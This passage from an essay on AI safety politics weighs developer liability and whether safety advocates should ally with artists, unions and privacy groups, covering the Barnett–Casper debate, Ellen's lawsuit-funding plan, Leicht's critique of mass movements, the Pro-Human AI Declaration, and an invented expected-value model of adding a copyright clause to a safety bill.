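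It would be harder to hold a developer liable for a deliberate attack. Suppose a man uses a chatbot's advice to poison the same water supply. The European Commission did not intend its AI Liability Directive to cover cases in which a person acted on an AI system's advice, because a court could trace the harm to that person without special rules. Under Blackburn's draft, the developer would argue that the poisoner was responsible and that nobody could expect it to foresee his crime. That argument would be weaker if testers had already warned that the chatbot gave such advice.

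Liability also deters less as the harm gets larger, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the waterworks accident would cost $400 million plus survivors' claims, which a large developer could pay. An engineered virus that killed 200,000 people would cost $2 trillion, more than Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading. If a disaster would already bankrupt a developer, liability gives it no extra financial reason to prevent a larger one.

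## Whether safety advocates should seek these alliances

Most of the creators and privacy groups that have made AI safer so far did so without intending to. Some safety advocates want to seek their help by backing artists' bills or paying for artists' lawsuits. Others think this would waste money or even make AI more dangerous, and the two sides have argued about it since 2022.

### The argument in four premises

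The case for an alliance with rights holders rests on four premises:

1. Limits on training data slow the development of dangerous AI.
2. Slower development is safer.
3. Rights holders bring legal standing, money and public sympathy.
4. Helping rights holders does not weaken safety rules.

The lawsuits so far offer little evidence that limits on data slow the leading developers, though a broad ruling against fair use might.

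Many safety advocates think slower AI development is safer because it would give researchers more time to find ways of controlling powerful systems. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, even Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced development. But a copyright rule would restrict only data, and companies would keep buying chips and improving their methods. If Congress lifted the rule after three years, companies could combine the previously restricted data with their new chips, and their models might improve suddenly. People in the field call this an overhang, and it could leave less time to react than steady progress would.

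Legal standing is one advantage of allying with copyright holders, because a safety group worried about a future pandemic has no injury to show a judge. But a court hearing a novelist's case will decide only whether the copying was lawful, so safety advocates would be relying on someone else's standing in a case that isn't about safety.

Money is a weaker reason for seeking these alliances than it used to be. Three weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political action committees favouring AI safety had become major funders. The committees' main opponent, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million from technology investors but reported no new donations in the latest quarter. Safety advocates may now have more money than many of the artists' groups they hope to recruit.

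Safety advocates need public sympathy. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, did worst in every demographic group. An illustrator who has lost commissions fits the message about jobs well, but a publishing company that wants licence fees does not. This suggests unions would make better partners than publishers.

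Sympathy also doesn't always lead to action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take part in politics.

Helping rights holders can weaken safety rules, depending on the kind of help. A safety group can file a court brief supporting novelists without changing any safety bill. But if it adds a copyright clause to its own bill, it gives AI companies another reason to oppose the bill and may lose the support of digital rights groups such as EFF.

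### Barnett's objections

In December 2022, artists covered ArtStation, a portfolio website, with protests against AI-generated pictures. Some planned to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, noticed that friends who worried about AI risk wanted to join in, although they cared little about copyright. He replied in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022).

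Barnett did not object to safety advocates saying that they also wanted to delay AI, for different reasons. He objected to their supporting the artists' own policies as "better than nothing". AI development depends on computing power, data and better algorithms, and blocking one of these leaves the others free to advance. The choice of what to block also affects what kind of AI people build, and some kinds may be easier to control than others. Artists choose restrictions that protect their incomes, so they would pick the safest ones only by coincidence.

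Barnett wrote that if Congress allowed commercial developers to train only on material in the public domain or under very permissive licences, talking to the resulting model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. More seriously, researchers might be unable to get data they needed for alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. The rule might then slow safety research as well as dangerous development.

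He also worried about lock-in. Once a country has built its AI law around copyright, its agencies, licensing businesses and lobbyists have reasons to keep it that way. Safety advocates who later found a much better rule could struggle to replace the old one.

Barnett's last objection was that such an alliance might be mildly dishonest, because a campaigner who talks about artists' pay while privately hoping to prevent extinction is hiding the real reason. He thought it better to argue for regulation on the grounds of extinction, which people naturally care about. This problem is the easiest to fix, because campaigners can state their reasons openly. However, artists may not like having a partner who tells reporters that their pay is not the reason for the campaign.

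Barnett made an exception for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. Then there might be little else to do but join vaguely friendly groups and help them pass badly designed rules, which he called "desperate, but sensible". He thought there was probably more time.

In December 2026, that test depends on whether powerful AI will arrive before the end of 2031, and many people in the field now expect it to. But if it arrives that soon, some alliances also become less useful. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and still has no ruling on fair use. Someone who expects powerful AI in three years should therefore prefer partners who can change a vote this month over those with a strong case on appeal.

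### Casper's replies

Stephen Casper, the researcher who later argued that auditors need to see inside AI models, disagreed with Barnett in a comment below the post. He thought Barnett had attacked a position nobody held, and that safety advocates could work with artists on a particular measure without adopting their whole programme or giving them power over AI policy.

Casper also thought that restrictions on image generators would do more good than Barnett allowed. He thought the worst harm from these tools came from fake sexual images used to harass and blackmail people, not from copying an artist's style. Strict copyright rules would make such tools less profitable, leaving companies less money for riskier research. The rules might also set precedents that courts could apply to other kinds of AI.

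Casper's best reply concerned alignment research. Barnett had shown that a data rule could make this research harder, but Casper pointed out that the rule could still help if it hindered dangerous development more. If a rule delays alignment research by three months and dangerous models by a year, safety researchers gain nine months. He asked for a plausible story in which the rule would hurt alignment researchers more than developers of dangerous models.

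One commenter argued that the most promising alignment methods start by having a model imitate people, so the model would learn human values less well if the law restricted whose writing it could use. Another replied that the most useful data, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, was mostly not public, so copyright would hardly affect it. The second view seems more accurate today, since developers pay people to write and rate examples.

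A more technical comment explains why even a rule that slows everyone down could be dangerous. Suppose a powerful system built with excellent methods but no safety measures needs 10 units of data and computing power. A safe version needs 20, and an unsafe system built by brute force with today's cruder methods needs 50. A cap of 30 is best because it stops the brute-force system and allows the safe one. A cap of 15 is worst because it allows only the unsafe 10-unit system. A cap of 5 stops all three, but if lawmakers later raise it gradually, they will pass through 15 on the way to 30.

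The units are invented, and the commenter was only guessing that the three amounts come in this order. If the guess is right, lawmakers need to know roughly where the cap should be, but copyright law would set it according to who owns the text.

Casper doubted that Congress would ever restrict training as severely as Barnett imagined, and so far he has been right. The two also disagreed less than their titles and openings suggest. Barnett admitted in the comments that he had been vague and said he was mainly asking people to be careful. He opposed, for example, giving money to the artists' lobbying group.

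Another commenter feared that copyright limits would slow responsible projects in Western countries without affecting less responsible ones elsewhere. An American court cannot stop a Chinese company from training on novels in China. The EU has tried to address this problem by requiring every developer that offers a general-purpose model there to respect EU copyright opt-outs, wherever the training took place. This requirement gives a foreign company a reason to comply only if it wants European customers.

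The worry about foreign competition also applies to safety laws, but it weakens the case for copyright limits more. A law that makes American developers protect their model weights from theft is useful even if China has no such law. Copyright limits would make AI safer mostly by delaying its development, and a foreign competitor that keeps going can cancel much of that benefit.

### Ellen's plan to pay for lawsuits

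In September 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, went further than Casper by proposing that safety donors pay for creators' lawsuits. Creators had already filed six class actions in the United States, but they and the researchers who supported them were short of money, and the safety movement had plenty.

Ellen preferred lawsuits to new legislation because lawsuits could use existing laws. He argued that lobbyists can weaken a bill on AI risk, but a company that has been sued can only try not to lose. He cited the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. If the copyright cases went well, donors could pay for other suits, such as those over underpaid data workers, unsafe products and pollution from data centres.

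He thought the strongest copyright case was in Europe, where he considered commercial data mining illegal because it damaged artists' normal business. This was a bold reading, since the EU's 2019 directive lets companies mine works whose owners have not opted out. For the United States, he cited a prediction market that gave a 24% chance that copyright law would make it illegal by 2027 to train generative AI on art from the web.

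Ellen also hoped the money would ease a feud. Researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination and exploitation, often resent how much donors spend on preventing future catastrophes. AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group based in Berlin, made a similar complaint in a 2025 position paper, citing the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to alignment research as a sign of how fear of superintelligence can overshadow every other problem. Ellen thought a grant to illustrators with no conditions attached would reduce the resentment, though it might not make the two camps like each other.

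One critic replied that most of these lawsuits would target the wrong problems. An AI system that runs on geothermal power, for example, is as dangerous as one that runs on coal. Laws that punish harm afterwards are also a poor defence against a model that suddenly becomes dangerous while its developer is still testing it.

The same critic warned that losing a case can set a bad precedent, which Ellen called a strong point. The critic was partly right, since the two California rulings of June 2025 favoured training on books. If safety donors had paid for those suits, they would have helped AI companies get those rulings.

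Another reader feared that nuisance suits would turn sympathetic employees of AI companies against the safety movement. Ellen answered that years of friendly relations had mostly helped those companies grow. They disagreed about whether safety advocates would gain more from access to AI companies or from pressure on them, and the later firings and resignations of safety staff at these companies do not clearly support either view.

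The most serious objection was that creators could get what they wanted without making AI any safer, because companies could pay them royalties or governments could replace their lost income. Ellen replied that creators want to be asked for permission, not just paid. But Anthropic's settlement with authors was much closer to the critic's prediction than to Ellen's hope, since it paid for past copying and let the company keep its models.

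A supporter of the plan argued by analogy that an environmental group trying to stop a coal plant would be foolish not to help neighbours who want to protect their view. Moving the plant would satisfy the neighbours and do nothing for the climate, but new sites are hard to find, so the company may give up altogether if the neighbours win.

The analogy is a good one, and it shows that the plan works only if the company has no alternative. But AI developers can buy, license or generate other text. A commenter raised the possibility of generating text at the time, linking to a Microsoft paper about a small model trained largely on artificial textbook-style text. Ellen doubted that such a model could handle as many situations as ChatGPT.

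### Leicht's case against a movement

Two years later, some safety advocates hoped to go well beyond a few lawsuits and build a popular movement that would unite people worried about jobs, children, privacy and art. Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) argues that such a movement would do more harm than good.

Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks that AI safety is an unusually bad cause for a mass movement because the right policies keep changing. A movement formed in 2023 to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, or special rules for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, would now be defending an outdated policy. Experts can drop such a demand quickly, but members who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal.

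Progress is also hard to measure, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety rule prevented. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and still know whether they are winning. Leicht expects that without such a measure, more popular causes, such as hostility to big companies, would take over the movement. Politicians could then satisfy it with laws that sound tough on AI but do little about the worst risks.

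Leicht also fears that opponents would call the movement astroturf, a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one. Senators abandoned the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws partly because they believed that public opposition was real. Leicht argues that the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition if safety donors had spent the previous year organising it.

Later events give this warning some support. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) described how video creators who usually covered romance novels or climate change were in Berkeley learning to talk about rogue AI. By September, Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) reported a wave of claims that AI safety was a paid influence campaign. Johnston argues that industry insiders were spreading these claims, but agrees that many well-funded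 groups are trying to get the public's attention. The industry might have made the accusation even without this outreach, but it would have had fewer examples to cite.

Creators are useful partners partly because this accusation doesn't fit them. A voice actor doesn't need to be paid to be angry about a copy of her voice. But if safety donors had been paying for her lawsuit, as Ellen suggested, her opponents would have had reason to question whose campaign it was.

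Leicht accepts some alliances. He recommends small organisations that credibly speak for one group about one issue, and he names artists and copyright as a possible example. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), he adds that broad coalitions, like the one against the moratorium, are good at stopping things but have little in common when they have to write a law.

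In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, social movement researcher Cathy Rogers says the climate movement can survive many internal quarrels because everyone in it wants to slow and reverse global heating. Hollywood writers, opponents of a local data centre and researchers who worry about superintelligence have no such shared aim. Rogers thinks they might find one if they met regularly.

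Leicht's critics reply that safety advocates have little to lose. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, cites a poll in which extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. A concern that ranks so low may need a coalition to get into a bill at all. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a campaign group, told Transformer that organised groups will shape whatever Congress passes, so those who stay away will be left out.

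Some go further and deny that the aims differ much. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), who managed Zohran Mamdani's campaign, describes AI safety as a fight against corporate power, in which laws about jobs or chatbots in schools also help because they reduce AI companies' profits. This seems too optimistic, because a law can greatly reduce a company's profits without making its most dangerous product any safer.

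Leicht's advice is partly tactical and partly based on his policy views. In his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, he has called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics", so he would presumably dislike some movements even if they succeeded. But someone who wants a pause can still accept his distinction between blocking a law and writing one.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The best evidence against Leicht is a coalition that formed a few months after he wrote. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 people together in New Orleans, including church leaders, trade unionists, and allies of both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in. The organisers invited no one from the AI industry because they had seen companies dominate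 similar meetings.

The result was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles published on 4 March. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It also calls for off-switches for powerful systems, independent oversight, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. According to Nguyen, 94% of those at the meeting approved even the least popular position.

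The signatories included SAG-AFTRA, the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association and Ed Newton-Rex, whose organisation Fairly Trained certifies AI models that use licensed data. Signatories from the privacy side included Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The Future of Life Institute lists them alongside safety groups such as PauseAI, ControlAI and Encode. Casper also signed.

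Privacy groups got a principle that people should be able to delete their personal data from AI training sets, but creators got nothing comparable, since none of the 33 principles mentions copyright or payment for training. The actors' union therefore signed on to a ban on superintelligence without getting its main demand. This and its support for SB 1047 are good evidence that the union can deliberately ally with safety advocates.

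The missing principle may also partly explain why so many groups could sign. A demand for payment might have divided people who agree on protecting children and requiring off-switches. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition supporting the principles, appeals to creators more vaguely, saying that AI "was built on our collective human knowledge and creativity".

The declaration leaves some of the hardest conflicts unresolved. One principle gives people the right to delete their data from active AI systems. Another says it should be possible to find out why a system caused harm and who is responsible. A company cannot always honour both, as with the retention of chat logs. Signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, so they did not have to choose between them. If Critch's account of ambiguous words is right, that choice will come when somebody drafts a bill.

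Polls do not settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) offered 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements, and 69% wanted superintelligence banned until it was proven safe. People who must choose between two stark positions can look more certain than they are, and they give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster.

The coalition has lasted beyond the meeting. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which the institute's Anthony Aguirre helped to found, has more than 50 member organisations and plans to coordinate work on state, federal and international policy. Leicht doubts that such different groups can agree on anything ambitious, but these groups have done so. They have not yet shown that they can agree on a law, which he also doubts, and when they agreed on the declaration, no member had been offered a deal that might tempt it to leave.

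### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate when a copyright clause is worth adding to a safety bill. Suppose the bill would be worth 100 points if it became law and has a 20% chance of passing without the clause. Its expected value is 0.20 × 100 = 20 points.

The bill's sponsors could add a copyright clause to win the support of a large group of rights holders. Negotiations weaken the safety duties, so the larger bill is worth only 80, but its chance of passing rises to 30%. Its expected value is 0.30 × 80 = 24, so the alliance looks worthwhile.

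But the rights holders might accept a separate settlement, such as a licensing deal with AI companies, and walk away. The authors would go back to the original bill with less time and more enemies, and its chance of passing would fall to 15%. It would then have an expected value of 15. If s is the chance of a separate settlement, the alliance is worth

24 × (1 − s) + 15 × s = 24 − 9s

This is more than 20 only if s is below 4/9, or about 44%. The alliance adds at most 4 points, and it subtracts 5 if the rights holders are certain to leave.

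The table changes one number at a time by a tenth, in the direction that makes the alliance less attractive.

| Input | Original | Changed | Highest acceptable chance of a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of passing alone** | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| **Chance of passing with the copyright clause** | 30% | 27% | 24% |
| **Value of the bill with the clause** | 80 | 72 | 24% |
| **Chance of passing after a settlement** | 15% | 13.5% | 38% |

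A small mistake about any of the first three numbers cuts the acceptable risk roughly in half. If the clause raises the chance of passing to only 25%, the alliance is not worth making, even if the partner is certain to stay. Safety advocates should therefore worry at least as much about how many votes a partner brings as about whether it will leave. They can estimate the votes by asking legislators, but a partner's loyalty is hard to judge until somebody makes the partner an offer.

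The calculation also assumes that a settlement is equally likely whether or not the bill would pass, which is probably wrong. AI companies have the most reason to pay off rights holders when the bill is close to becoming law. Suppose they do so in a third of the cases in which the larger bill would have passed, and never otherwise. The overall chance of a settlement is then 10%, far below the break-even point of 44%, but the larger bill passes only 20% of the time. That is worth 16 points, and the original bill's chances after a settlement add 1.5. The alliance is therefore worth 17.5 points, less than the 20 from going alone.

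Other costs and benefits don't appear in the numbers. The rights holders might have supported the bill without a clause, as SAG-AFTRA did with SB 1047. The safety advocates might settle before the rights holders do. Even a failed alliance could leave useful contacts for the next fight over preemption.

The example also allows only one attempt, but sponsors can usually reintroduce a bill that fails. If they can try once a year for five years, with the same chance each time, the original bill has a 67% chance of eventually passing and an expected value of about 67 points. The larger bill has an 83% chance, but it is worth only 80 points if it passes, so its expected value is just under 67. The original is then very slightly better even if the rights holders never leave. With four attempts or fewer, the larger bill has the higher expected value.

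The answer changes at Barnett's five years only by coincidence, and other numbers would move that point. The calculation also leaves out the longer protection that an early law would give people. But it supports the reasoning behind Barnett's exception, because a weak bill that can pass now is worth more when there may be no time for another attempt.
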